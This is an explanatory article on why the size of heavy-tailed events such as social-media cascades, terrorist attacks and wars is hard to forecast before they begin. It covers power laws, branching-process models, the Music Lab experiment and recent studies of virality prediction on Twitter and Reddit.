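# Why the size of rare, heavy-tailed events is so hard to forecast before they begin

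## The forecasting problem and its terms

The size of an event is its final magnitude, such as the number of times people reshare a post, the deaths in a terrorist attack or a war, or the strength of the shaking in an earthquake. Some kinds of event have no typical size. Nearly all such events stay small, but a very few become enormous and account for a large part of the attention, damage or death. Researchers can often describe the whole population of these events fairly well, but forecasting the size of one particular event before it begins is much harder.

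Twitter (now X) is convenient for studying the problem because its posts and reshares leave a record. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) collected 852 million tweets posted by 51 million users in February 2015, each linking to at least one of 100 popular websites. They counted retweets until the end of March. Each tweet starts a cascade, the chain of reshares that follows it. Fewer than 3% of the cascades reached ten retweets, while a few grew orders of magnitude larger.

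A minute before one of these tweets went out, a forecaster could have known the author's follower count, the tweet's subject, the website it linked to, and how the author's earlier tweets had done. For an author with about 100 followers, the safe forecast was zero retweets, since an average tweet from such a user got none. That forecast would nearly always have been right or almost right, but it would have missed every cascade large enough to matter.

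### Four questions about size

People who want to "predict" cascades, wars or earthquakes may have any of four questions in mind:

- How large will this event be? The answer is a number, such as 340 retweets.
- Will this event pass a threshold? The answer is yes or no, or a probability of yes.
- Which of many events will be the largest? The answer is an ordering, and it can be right even if every number behind it is wrong.
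- How often do large events occur? The answer is a rate for the whole population, such as one cascade in 4,000. It does not pick out any particular event.

Researchers have often conflated these. In slides for a talk on the Twitter work, Martin and colleagues compared four earlier studies. Hong and Davison (2010) asked whether an item would be retweeted at all. Jenders, Kasneci and Naumann (2013) asked whether it would reach a chosen number of retweets, Tan and colleagues (2014) which of two items would do better, and Cheng and colleagues (2014) whether a cascade would double. The results ranged from "better than baseline" to "high accuracy", but none of the four studies tried to predict a cascade's final size. The "high accuracy" result was for the threshold question, and Martin and colleagues point out that a naive baseline also did extremely well on it.

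The difficulty of a forecast depends on when it is made as well as on what it predicts. An ex-ante forecast uses only what someone could have known before the event began. An early-observation forecast is made after the forecaster has watched the first part of the event, which some researchers call "peeking". Cheng and colleagues made early-observation forecasts, since a cascade has to exist before anyone can ask whether it will double. These forecasts are generally much more accurate than ex-ante ones, because a post that does well in its first hour tends to keep doing well, whatever caused its early success.

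The two kinds of forecast also serve different purposes. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total box office, and a distributor can use it to adjust the marketing, but it comes too late to help a studio decide which film to make. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts describe peeking as a change of objective, from explaining which features bring success to detecting early which cascades will keep spreading. Both aims are legitimate, but a good result from early observation is not evidence that someone could have predicted the success before it began.

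### Heavy tails

The standard measure of how often large events occur is the exceedance probability, P(size > x), which is the chance that an event is larger than a threshold x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than exponentially as x rises. If retweet counts followed an exponential distribution, every extra 100 retweets would divide the probability by the same factor. Under the usual heavy-tailed distributions, each extra 100 divides it by a smaller factor than the 100 before, so very large counts remain plausible.

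Human height, by contrast, follows a bell curve, in which values cluster around an average and large departures are extremely rare. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares the tallest and shortest men on record, at 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. For the populations of American towns and cities, the ratio of largest to smallest is at least 150,000. Knowing the average helps to predict a person's height but is of little use for predicting a town's population.

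The best-known heavy-tailed curve is the power law. Above some minimum size x_min, its exceedance probability is

P(size > x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

where the number a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. In practice the formula rarely holds all the way down to the smallest events, which is why it needs x_min.

Under a power law, multiplying the threshold by a given factor always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same amount. With a = 1.4, raising the threshold tenfold makes events above it 10^1.4, or about 25, times rarer, whether the step goes from 100 to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. Doubling the threshold makes them only about 2.6 times rarer. Under a bell curve, going from two standard deviations above the average to four makes an observation about 700 times rarer, and going from four to eight makes it about 50 billion times rarer still.

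This value of a is realistic. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, traced about a billion Twitter cascades from 2011 and 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 members, including the original poster. About one in 4,000 reached 100 members and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000, so a tenfold increase in size made cascades about 25 times rarer. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, estimated the same tail exponent, give or take 0.2, for deaths in terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. Their fit starts at 12 deaths, so about one in 25 attacks that killed at least 12 people should have killed at least 120.

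Heavy tails also appear beyond these two cases. *From Niche to Mainstream* (2025) reports them on six platforms, including Reddit, Facebook and the much older Usenet, in the number of people who comment on a post.

Many papers report the exponent of the probability density, which describes how common events of about size x are, instead of the exponent of the exceedance probability. The density exponent equals a + 1. Clauset and colleagues give a density exponent of 2.4 for terrorist attacks, which means a = 1.4, and *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) gives 2.57 for cascades on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, which means a = 1.57. A reader who mistook 2.4 for the exceedance exponent would conclude that a tenfold larger attack is about 250 times rarer, when the right figure is about 25.

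### What happens to averages

A power law has a finite mean only if a is above 1, and a finite variance (the average squared distance from the mean) only if a is above 2. With a = 1.4, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.

The mean in that case is 3.5 times x_min, but half of all events are smaller than 1.64 times x_min, so most events are well below average. Newman's formulas also imply that the largest 1% of events would account for about 27% of the total.

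Any actual list of events has a finite variance, but if the underlying distribution has infinite variance, the figure computed from the list does not converge as the list grows. It depends mostly on the few largest entries, and from time to time a new record pushes it up again. In the terrorism data, the average attack killed 4.35 people, the standard deviation was 31.6 and the deadliest attack killed 2,749. For wars, Newman's estimate, based on battle deaths relative to population, corresponds to a = 0.8, which would make even the mean infinite. No war can kill more people than exist, so the power law must break down at some size. Below that size, though, the average of past wars is a poor guide to the average of the next few.

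If a forecaster must name a single number and is scored by squared error, the best choice is the mean. Miotto and Altmann (2014), in *Predictability of Extreme Events in Social Media*, point out that with heavy tails the mean and standard deviation may not be defined, so such forecasts depend sensitively on the data used to make them. They prefer to ask whether an item will pass a threshold. Every item above the threshold then counts once, however large it is, so a single extreme success cannot dominate the evaluation. However, a forecast with a threshold of 1,000 reshares does not distinguish a post that just passes it from one that reaches a million.

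### Power laws and their look-alikes

Data that look like a power law may come from another distribution. The most common alternative is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. Its tail is also heavy, but steepens as sizes grow.

Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that earlier researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but the tests ruled out a log-normal distribution for only one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads. The California earthquake data failed the test for a pure power law and fitted better with a cut-off, which makes the largest events rarer than a pure power law would. In trials on artificial data with 100 observations or fewer, the test typically could not reject a power law even when the numbers came from an exponential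 distribution, which has no heavy tail. The data set on wars was only slightly larger, with 115 entries.

A power law that appears to fit a small sample can fail in a larger one. Ferres and Gonçalves (2026), in *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, studied how far 4.4 million mobile-phone users in Chile travelled. A power-law tail looks real in samples of 1,000 to 100,000 trips, the range of the classic studies, but disappears in samples of several million. They argue that trips within neighbourhoods, cities and regions each follow a roughly log-normal curve, and that the mixture resembles a power law. On MoltBook, where the fit covers cascades of 104 or more, the power law fits only marginally better than the log-normal.

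The choice of curve may hardly matter within the range of the data, but it matters a great deal beyond it. A log-normal curve can match the power law above over one tenfold increase in size, with events becoming 25 times rarer on both curves. If the log-normal has a typical spread (a standard deviation of 2 in the natural logarithm of size), events become nearly 90 times rarer over the next tenfold increase and about 300 times rarer over the one after that, while on the power law they become 25 times rarer each time. Anyone estimating how often events much larger than any on record occur has to pick a curve, and the record may give little reason to prefer either.

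### Scoring a forecast

Researchers judge forecasts by several measures, which can give very different results for the same forecast. In the invented case in the table, a forecaster looks at 1,000 posts before they go out and raises an alarm for each one that seems likely to become large.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became large | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Stayed ordinary | 49 | 931 | 980 |
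| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event of interest occurs, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The hit rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of large events that the forecaster caught, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary events that set off an alarm, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 15 of 64, or 23%.

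So even with a good hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, three in four of the forecaster's alarms are false, because ordinary posts far outnumber large ones. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because this forecaster classifies 94.6% of posts correctly, while one who never raised an alarm would classify 98% correctly.

Most forecasting models give each event a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold brings more hits and more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve", where the curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold changes) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the forecast ranks a randomly chosen large event above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the invented case, with only "alarm" and "no alarm"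 as scores and ties counting half, the AUC is 0.85, even though the precision is only 23%.

For forecasts of size itself, the usual measure is R², the share of the variance in outcomes that a forecast accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² is 0 for a model that always forecasts the average and 1 for a model whose forecasts are perfect. The best ex-ante model that Martin and colleagues built for Twitter had an R² below one half. Because R² squares the errors, a few giant events can dominate it, so some researchers use the logarithm of size instead.

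Any of these measures can overstate how well a model forecasts if it has memorised its data. An out-of-sample test corrects for this by using cases that played no part in building the model. Martin and colleagues built their model on tweets from the first three weeks of February and tested it on those from the last week, which also follows the order in which a real forecaster would get the data.

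Hofman and colleagues' reanalysis of the same tweets shows how much the choice of measure matters. They used a single simple model, which forecasts a cascade's size from the average past performance of the person posting. A researcher who computed the AUC on a subset of the data could call its forecasts "extremely accurate". Another who computed R² on the whole data set, using logarithms of size, would report that 60% of the variance remained unexplained.

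## How chance makes identical starts end at different sizes

Some of the variance that forecasts leave unexplained comes from chance as events grow. Cascades and epidemics spread from person to person, and each step is partly random, so two posts with the same author, wording and appeal can end at very different sizes. A simple model called the branching process can be used to calculate how much those sizes vary.

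### A cascade from one seed

One person, the seed, posts a link. A few people reshare it, each of them prompts a few more reshares, and the cascade ends when a round produces no reshares. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further reshares that each member of the cascade directly causes. It is unrelated to R², the measure of forecast accuracy. The actual number varies around R by chance. In the simplest version of the model, every member has the same R, and the number of reshares each one causes follows an independent Poisson distribution, which describes counts when many people each have a small chance of acting. With R = 0.5, about 61% of members cause no further reshares, 30% cause one and 9% cause two or more.

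If R is below 1, every cascade dies out sooner or later. To find its mean total size m, counting the seed, it helps to notice that each direct reshare starts a cascade of its own with the same statistics as the whole. The total is therefore the seed plus, on average, R such cascades:

m = 1 + R × m, so m = 1/(1 − R)

The variance V works in a similar way. Part of it comes from the sizes of those cascades, each of which has variance V. The rest comes from their number, which under a Poisson distribution has variance R:

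V = R × V + R × m², so V = R/(1 − R)³

The table gives the results for four values of R, along with the chance that a cascade never grows beyond its seed and the chances that it reaches 100 and 1,000 members.

| R | Mean size | Standard deviation | No reshares at all | 100 or more members | 1,000 or more members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% | under 1 in 10 billion | practically never |
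| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 39% | 4.1% | 0.15% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% | 7.1% | 1.7% |

The cascades in each row start out identical. At R = 0.99 the average cascade has 100 members, but more than half of cascades stop at one or two members, and one in 60 reaches 1,000. A forecaster who knew R exactly could state these odds before the post went out, but could not predict which outcome would happen.

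The sizes also come to resemble a power law as R approaches 1. The exact chance that a cascade ends with n members is e^(−Rn) × (Rn)^(n−1) / n!, and for large n this is close to a constant times

n^(−1.5) × e^(−n/c), where c = 1/(R − 1 − ln R)

Well below the cut-off c, the first factor dominates and sizes follow a power law with a density exponent of 1.5, and so a tail exponent a of 0.5. Well above c, the second factor dominates and larger cascades become exponentially rarer. The cut-off is about 5 members at R = 0.5, 190 at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. At R = 1 there is no cut-off, and a tenfold increase in size makes cascades only about three times rarer. Chance alone can therefore produce a very wide range of sizes, even if all posts are equally good.

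A forecaster also has to know R very precisely. Suppose they estimate it at 0.90 when the true value is 0.95. The estimate is only about 5% too low, but it doubles the gap between R and 1. Size depends on that gap, so the forecast mean is 10 when the true mean is 20. The error is far worse for very large cascades. The true chance of reaching 1,000 members is about one in 660, roughly 150 times the forecast chance.

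Real cascades probably have a much lower R than this. Goel and colleagues simulated cascades on networks of 25 million people. The results matched Twitter best when R was about 0.5 and follower counts ranged from ten to a million. When everyone had a similar number of contacts and every post was equally infectious, sizes stayed close to the mean, with no heavy tail. In the version that matched, a post that most people ignored could still spread widely if it happened to reach someone with a huge following.

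For any distribution of reshares per member, the variance in final size is σ²/(1 − R)³, where R is the mean number of further reshares a member causes and σ² is the variance in that number. A few members with vast followings can therefore make final sizes vary far more, even if R stays the same.

### When popularity attracts more popularity

In the branching process, a person's decision to reshare a post does not depend on how popular it already is. But in many markets, bestseller lists and download counts steer people towards whatever is already ahead, an effect sociologists call cumulative advantage.

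An urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how much copying can widen the range of outcomes. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and 1,000 listeners arrive one at a time to download one of them. If each listener chooses by tossing a fair coin, either song's final share will be between 47% and 53% in about 95% of runs. If each listener instead chooses a song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads, every final share from almost nothing to almost everything is equally likely. The shares settle down within each run, so the winner may look like the obvious favourite, but a rerun would settle at different shares.

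Real markets can't be rerun, so it is hard to show that a success was partly luck. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, use the example of the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected. Someone who thinks its success was partly luck cannot easily convince a fan, who can always answer that the book had what readers wanted, whatever the publishers thought. Settling the matter would require releasing the book many times into identical worlds.

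Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this on a small scale with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands, which visitors could play, rate and download for free. Two experiments drew 14,341 people, most of them through a website for teenagers. In each experiment the researchers assigned about 1,400 people at random to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others went into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

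The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second listed them by popularity, which made the download counts much harder to ignore. Visitors to the influence worlds had about a 20% chance of playing the current most popular song in the first experiment and almost 50% in the second.

Some differences between worlds would have arisen without social influence, because an average song had only about 20 downloads per world. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group into two random halves and measured how much a song's market share differed between them. In both experiments, the shares differed more between pairs of influence worlds than between these halves, and the gap was too large for sampling to explain. Influence also made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 for complete inequality,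 was between 0.45 and 0.56 in the influence worlds of the second experiment, compared with 0.19 in the independent group.

The stronger form of influence raised unpredictability by about 50% over the weaker form. The evidence for this increase is less firm, since Salganik and Watts calculate a roughly 6% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. The participants also differed somewhat between the two experiments, with 36% female in the first and 74% in the second.

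Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, where listeners couldn't see what others had chosen. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank from world to world, while the best songs varied most in market share, because a top song could become a runaway hit in one world but not in another.

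Averaging a song's results across the worlds removes much of this variation. Salganik and Watts report a correlation of 0.93 between songs' average ranks in the first experiment and those in the second. So a record company that could launch a song in eight parallel markets would have a good idea of its average performance. In practice it gets one market, where the result depends on both the song's appeal and who happened to hear it first.

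In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, outcomes were again more unpredictable with social influence than without it, though apparently less so than in the second experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect that this was because people in the influence worlds listened to about seven songs each, compared with three or four in the second experiment, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. The two groups of participants also had different tastes. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third.

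The Music Lab was an unusual market, with few songs, no advertising and no reviews. The researchers expect social influence to be stronger elsewhere, which would make success even less predictable. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes another experiment, in which the researchers inverted the popularity ranking in a music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the inverted ranking did not last for the market as a whole.

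Macy and colleagues used the same design to study political opinions, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the limits of prediction. They asked 4,581 people about 20 new issues, such as robot lawyers and genetic privacy, and let some participants see how earlier members of their own party had answered. Those participants divided more sharply along party lines, but which party took which side of an issue could differ between worlds. The first ten participants' answers predicted the outcome better than the parties' underlying preferences did.

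### Dividing the variance into skill and luck

Martin and colleagues turn this mixture of quality and chance into a formula. They borrow the terms "skill" and "luck" from Mauboussin's book *The Success Equation*. Skill, Q, covers every stable attribute that affects success, including a post's appeal to its particular audience. Luck is randomness that does not depend on those attributes. If S is the final size, the best possible forecast that uses Q has

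R² = 1 − E[Var(S|Q)] / Var(S)

Var(S) is the variance of size over all events. Var(S|Q) is the variance among events with the same skill, and E[…] is its average over all skill levels. If events with the same skill always ended at the same size, this average would be zero and R² would be 1. R² is 0 when skill makes no difference, as in roulette, because the average then equals the total variance. Tennis is near 1, according to Mauboussin.

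Suppose half of all posts in the branching process have R = 0.5 and half have R = 0.9, and a forecaster knows which is which. The two groups have mean sizes of 2 and 10, so the variance between them is 16. The variances within the groups are 4 and 900, which average 452. The forecaster's R² is therefore 16/468, or about 3%, even though the forecaster knows everything about each post that can be known in advance.

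That figure would be much higher if the authors had very different audiences. Suppose each follower has a one-in-1,000 chance of resharing a post, and R is 0.5 from then on. An author with 1,000 followers can expect two reshares in total, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the actual number depends almost entirely on chance. An author with a million followers can expect 2,000, with a standard deviation of only 89, because the random variation in about a thousand small cascades largely averages out. Anyone who knows which author is posting can therefore predict most of the difference in their reshare counts.

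### Eight billion simulated cascades

To estimate the ceiling on R² for something closer to Twitter, Martin and colleagues built a network of 7 million simulated users, a few of whom had far more connections than the rest. Each cascade started from one user. In each round, every user who had just received the content had a fixed chance of passing it to each connected user who had not. The researchers defined R as this chance multiplied by the average number of connections, and used it to measure the content's quality.

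The researchers took 10,000 starting users and 800 values of R, and ran each combination 1,000 times, producing 8 billion cascades. The repeated runs served the same purpose as the worlds of the Music Lab. Since all 1,000 runs of a combination had the same starting user and R, any difference in final size came from the random draws during the cascade. The researchers then weighted the results so that the mix of starting users matched Twitter's.

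When all products were identical and R was set between 0.2 and 0.3 to match the average cascade size in the Twitter data, the ceiling on R² was about 0.93. The starting user was the only difference between cascades that a forecaster could know beforehand. The high ceiling therefore means that chance does little to limit forecasts when cascades differ mainly in the size of the starting user's audience.

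The ceiling fell sharply once products differed in R. When R averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 15% of that value, R² dropped to about 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew every product's R exactly. Martin and colleagues suggest this happens because more variety means more products with a high R, whose cascades are larger and much more variable. The example with two kinds of post shows the same effect, since nearly all the variance there came from the group with R = 0.9.

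The structure of the network must also play a part. A standard deviation of 15% puts most products between R = 0.14 and R = 0.26. In the plain branching process those two values give mean sizes of 1.16 and 1.35, so the difference would hardly matter. But in a network with very unequal connections, large outbreaks become possible at a much lower R. The threshold Goel and colleagues give for random networks is

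1/(1 + (standard deviation of connections / mean connections)²)

If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the threshold is 0.1 instead of 1. A small rise in R can then greatly change how far a post spreads and how much its spread varies from run to run.

Finally, Martin and colleagues gave the forecaster only a noisy estimate of R. With a true value of 0.3, R² was about 0.8 when the typical error was 20% of R, and below 0.6 when it was 30%. These runs again used identical products, so a forecaster who knew that all products had the same R could ignore the noisy estimates without predicting any worse. The drop in R² applies to a forecaster who takes each estimate at face value, or whose products really do differ by about that much. Outside a simulation, products normally do differ like this, and nobody can measure a post's R to within 20% before anyone has seen it.

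### From the simulation to real events

These ceilings come from a simulated network, and it is unclear how well they hold for Twitter, let alone for other kinds of event. Martin and colleagues call their model "a dramatic simplification of reality". It leaves out the tendency of people's contacts to know one another, the limits on their attention, and the possibility that someone reshares a post only after seeing it several times. Any of these could raise or lower the ceilings.

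A model can match the observed distribution of cascade sizes and still misrepresent how individual cascades grow, which is what matters for a ceiling on prediction. The best model that Goel and colleagues found reproduced how often large cascades occur, but not the variety in their structure. Some real cascades consist of one huge broadcast and others of many small steps, while the simulated ones were more alike.

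Identical starts lead to different sizes in other models too. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which Holme and Takaguchi paused simulated epidemics at successive moments and reran each one 1,000 times from the same state. The final sizes differed, so even complete information about who was infected was not enough to predict them. How much they differed depended on the network and the infection rate, so no single limit on forecast accuracy applies to every case.

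Other features of the same process may be easier to forecast than size. In simulations by Colizza and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues also review, epidemics spread between cities along the world's airline routes. Individual infections were random, but the disease tended to follow the same few main routes from run to run. These routes were more predictable when the outbreak began in a smaller city with few connections than when it began at a major hub.

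The result also depends on the choice of R² as the measure, and Martin and colleagues list its sensitivity to outliers among the open problems in their slides. The highest achievable R² can be low even when a forecaster has useful information about which events could become large. In the example with two kinds of post, knowing R gave an R² of only 3%, yet practically every cascade that reaches 100 members comes from the group with R = 0.9. A forecaster who knows R can therefore rule out half of all posts and predict which will reach 100 members with an AUC of about 0.75, although fewer than 2% of the remaining posts do.

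A harder problem is deciding what counts as luck. In the simulation, luck is whatever the computer's random numbers produce. On Twitter, each draw stands for whether a person was online, had already seen the story, and felt like sharing it. Someone with better data could measure some of this. The models that Martin and colleagues fitted to real tweets stopped improving well short of the simulated ceiling of 0.93. The researchers take this as a sign of intrinsic randomness, but accept that better features might still be found.

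Part of the disagreement disappears once the time of the forecast is fixed. If a celebrity opens the app ten minutes after a post goes out, that has causes, and perhaps a detailed enough record of the celebrity's morning would reveal them. But it is still luck for a forecast made before the post goes out, because nobody could have had that information in time. Any estimate of how much luck is involved therefore depends on when the forecast is made and what data it uses.

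The Music Lab experiment is better evidence than the simulation that chance matters among real people. The researchers randomly assigned people to worlds that had the same songs, so a song's hidden quality cannot explain why it did well in one world and badly in another. The experiment does not measure how much chance matters in other settings.

Without such reruns, the two explanations are difficult to separate. Xu and colleagues discuss a challenge in which 160 teams used surveys of more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes, such as school grades and eviction, when the children were 15. The best R² was 0.23, and for four of the six outcomes no team exceeded 0.06. The teams used different methods but made very similar errors. We would expect this if the outcomes depended heavily on chance, but also if the survey had missed something important, because every team used the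 same data.

Some of the information needed to forecast wars is deliberately hidden. Chadefaux, whose work on conflict Xu and colleagues summarise, argues that governments and armed groups have private information and reasons to conceal it or send false signals. Their decisions may look random to outsiders when they are not. They can also change their plans once they learn what others are predicting, so publishing a forecast may be enough to make it wrong.

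## How much can be predicted from what is known beforehand

The forecaster in the simulations knew each post's R, but a real forecaster has to estimate it from what is known about the post and its author beforehand. Researchers have measured how well this information predicts a post's spread, first on Twitter and more recently on Reddit. Seismologists have asked a similar question about earthquakes, which are purely physical.

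### The author's record

Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, predicted the sizes of Twitter cascades from features of the content and of the person who posted it. According to Martin and colleagues, whose study builds on that work, the person's past success was by far the most informative feature, and once the model included it, the other features added little. The best model had an R² of about 0.34 for single cascades, but about 0.98 when the researchers compared average predicted sizes with average actual sizes.

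Both figures can be right, because luck largely cancels out in an average. Suppose a forecaster sorts posts into groups that share the same forecast. Single posts scatter widely around it, and with an R² of 0.34 this scatter makes up 0.66 of the total variance. In the average of n independent posts, the scatter shrinks to 0.66/n. If the forecasts are right on average and the groups are equally large, then

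R² for group averages = 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.66/n)

With 100 posts in each group, this comes to 0.98. A company that pays many people to post about its product could therefore estimate the total number of reshares in advance, though each person would have little idea how their own post would do. With very heavy tails, the groups may have to be much larger, because one giant cascade can dominate a group's average.

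A close match between averages rules out systematic error, but the forecaster may still lack useful information. Someone who knows nothing about the individual posts can forecast the overall average for every post and be right on average, with an R² of 0. Martin and colleagues therefore seem to conclude too much when they take the close match as a sign that some of the error on single cascades comes from randomness in the process itself.

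In their own study of the 852 million tweets described earlier, Martin and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and gave them several kinds of information:

- The content features were the website, subject, time of posting and a spam score.
- The basic author features were the numbers of followers, accounts followed and earlier tweets, and the age of the account.
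- The topic features came from the titles of 23 million Twitter Lists, in which users group accounts by theme. The researchers used them to assign 16 million popular or active users to 100 topics, and then measured how well each tweet matched its author's usual topic.
- Past success was the average number of retweets for the author's last 200 tweets, and likewise for the last 200 tweets that contained the same link.

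Content and topic alone gave an R² close to zero. Adding the link's past success left it well below 0.05, though links that nobody had tweeted before had no record to use. Basic facts about the author gave almost 0.2. Adding the author's past success raised R² to 0.42 on all tweets and 0.48 on the 183 million for which every feature was available. The author's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features combined. Knowing whether a tweet was on its author's usual topic added very little, although the researchers had expected such tweets to do better.

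An R² of 0.48 is of limited use to someone deciding what to post. Past success distinguishes between authors, and much of the variance on Twitter is between people with huge audiences and people with almost none. If an author's last 200 tweets averaged 50 retweets, the forecast for the next one is about 50, regardless of its content. Predicting which of that author's tweets will spread most widely requires using their content, which was nearly useless for prediction in this study.

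*The Single-File Test* (2026), a small study of posts on X about web pages written by language models, had a similar result. The strongest signal of how many views a post would get in 24 hours was the state of the account beforehand, not the technical quality of the page. A model built from four technical and audio measurements predicted poorly out of sample, even though the researchers had chosen those measurements using the full data set, which should have made the model look better than it was.

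### Models that read the post

The random forests in the Twitter study used crude content features, labels such as the website and the subject, rather than the article or picture itself. Neural networks can now process text and images directly, so content might predict more than it did in 2016.

Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, tested how well virality can be predicted early, using 46,578 memes from 25 Reddit communities in eight language groups. They trained their models on posts from 21 March to 15 May 2025 and tested them on those from the rest of May. They combined each meme's votes, comments and speed of growth into a score, adjusted for community size. A clustering algorithm set the cut-off for counting a meme as viral, and 4.73% of the training posts were above it.

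The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against hit rate as the alarm threshold changes. The area is roughly the average precision over all hit rates. Random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, here about 0.05, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A neural network that processed only the images scored 0.06, barely better than guessing. One that processed the text scored 0.13, and one that processed both scored 0.10. Another model used labels from Google's Gemini for each meme's tone, topic, template and other features, and it also scored 0.13. That is nearly three times the score for guessing, so content carries some information, but precision would still be low. A model that also had the first two hours of votes and comments scored 0.65.

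Dogan and colleagues report 0.35 for "network" features alone, but only some of these features, such as the author's accumulated votes and the size of the community, are known before posting. Others record how long the post stayed in Reddit's "New" listing and whether it moved to "Hot", which depend on how people have already reacted. The researchers give no separate figure for the features known beforehand. Their label also measures success relative to the community, so a viral meme in a small group may have reached far fewer people than an ordinary one in a large group.

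News and discussion posts may be somewhat easier to predict. In *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 788,873 posts from ten Reddit communities between 2021 and 2023. They called a post viral if it was in the top 10% of its community and had a score of at least 100, which gave a base rate of 9.7%. A model given the text, the community and the time of posting had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.34, about three and a half times the score for random guessing.

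They then added the topics that had surged on Wikipedia during the previous week, because they expected a post to do better if the public was already interested in its subject. Adding these topics and the year of posting raised the area by only 0.015, and the year alone accounted for 0.012 of that. At the threshold they chose, the full model caught 53% of viral posts, and 32% of the posts it flagged were viral.

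Even these modest results may be better than a true forecast would achieve. Somvanshi and colleagues wanted to know whether posts matched current public interest, so they split the posts at random instead of testing on later ones. The model could therefore train on one post about a news story and be tested on another about the same story.

### A much higher figure from images

Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, report far better results from content. They studied 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities, including r/conspiracy and r/politics. Their models had an AUC of 0.83 for single posts and 0.957 for cascades (groups of posts that shared the same image), but each figure has a different problem.

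Single posts were labelled successful if they ranked in the top 20% on an index equal to votes plus comments, divided by the post's age in hours plus one. The researchers describe the index as a measure of early bursts of attention, but the posts were more than three and a half years old on average. The index therefore mostly measures lifetime engagement divided by age, and two equally popular posts can get different labels because one is older. It also doesn't adjust for the community, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising the kind of image common in a busy community, without knowing which images do well there. The reported accuracy was 87%, compared with 80% for never predicting success.

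The cascade result has a more serious flaw. Chauhan and colleagues averaged the text and image features over all the posts in a finished cascade, including reposts that did not exist when it began. The strongest predictors were counts of posts in the cascade that their software had flagged as misinformation or AI-generated. A cascade with 20 flagged posts must have at least 20 posts, so these counts already contain much of the information about its final size.

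The label, structural virality, makes this worse. It is the average number of steps between two posts in a cascade. When a repost had no explicit crosspost link, the researchers connected it to the one immediately before it, so nearly every cascade became a single chain. In a chain of n posts, the average distance is (n + 1)/3, so structural virality is little more than another measure of size. The paper does not state what share of cascades counted as viral or how the researchers separated training cascades from test cascades.

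| Study | Information used | Share counted as large | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogan and colleagues | Images, text and context | 4.7% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Somvanshi and colleagues | Text, community and posting time | 9.7% | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Chauhan and colleagues, single posts | Images and text | 20% | 0.83 | Not reported |
| Chauhan and colleagues, cascades | Averages and counts from finished cascades | Not stated | 0.957 | Not reported |

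The middle two rows have the same AUC. Only one of the two studies reports more than the AUC, and about two in three of its alarms were false. An AUC of 0.83 therefore doesn't show that images have made popularity easy to predict.

The choice of posts can also make a model look more accurate than it would be in practice. Dogan and colleagues mention an earlier study that compared only the top 5% of memes with the bottom 5%. Its accuracy was about 80%, but a forecaster working with real posts would also have to include the 90% in between.

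A user can also ask a language model whether a draft post will do well. Somvanshi and colleagues describe a test in which El-Amrany and colleagues gave several language models 25,000 Reddit posts and no training examples. Models trained specifically for the task did better. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also reports limitations of language models as predictors, but the forecasts in its benchmark use the first replies, so it does not measure prediction before publication.

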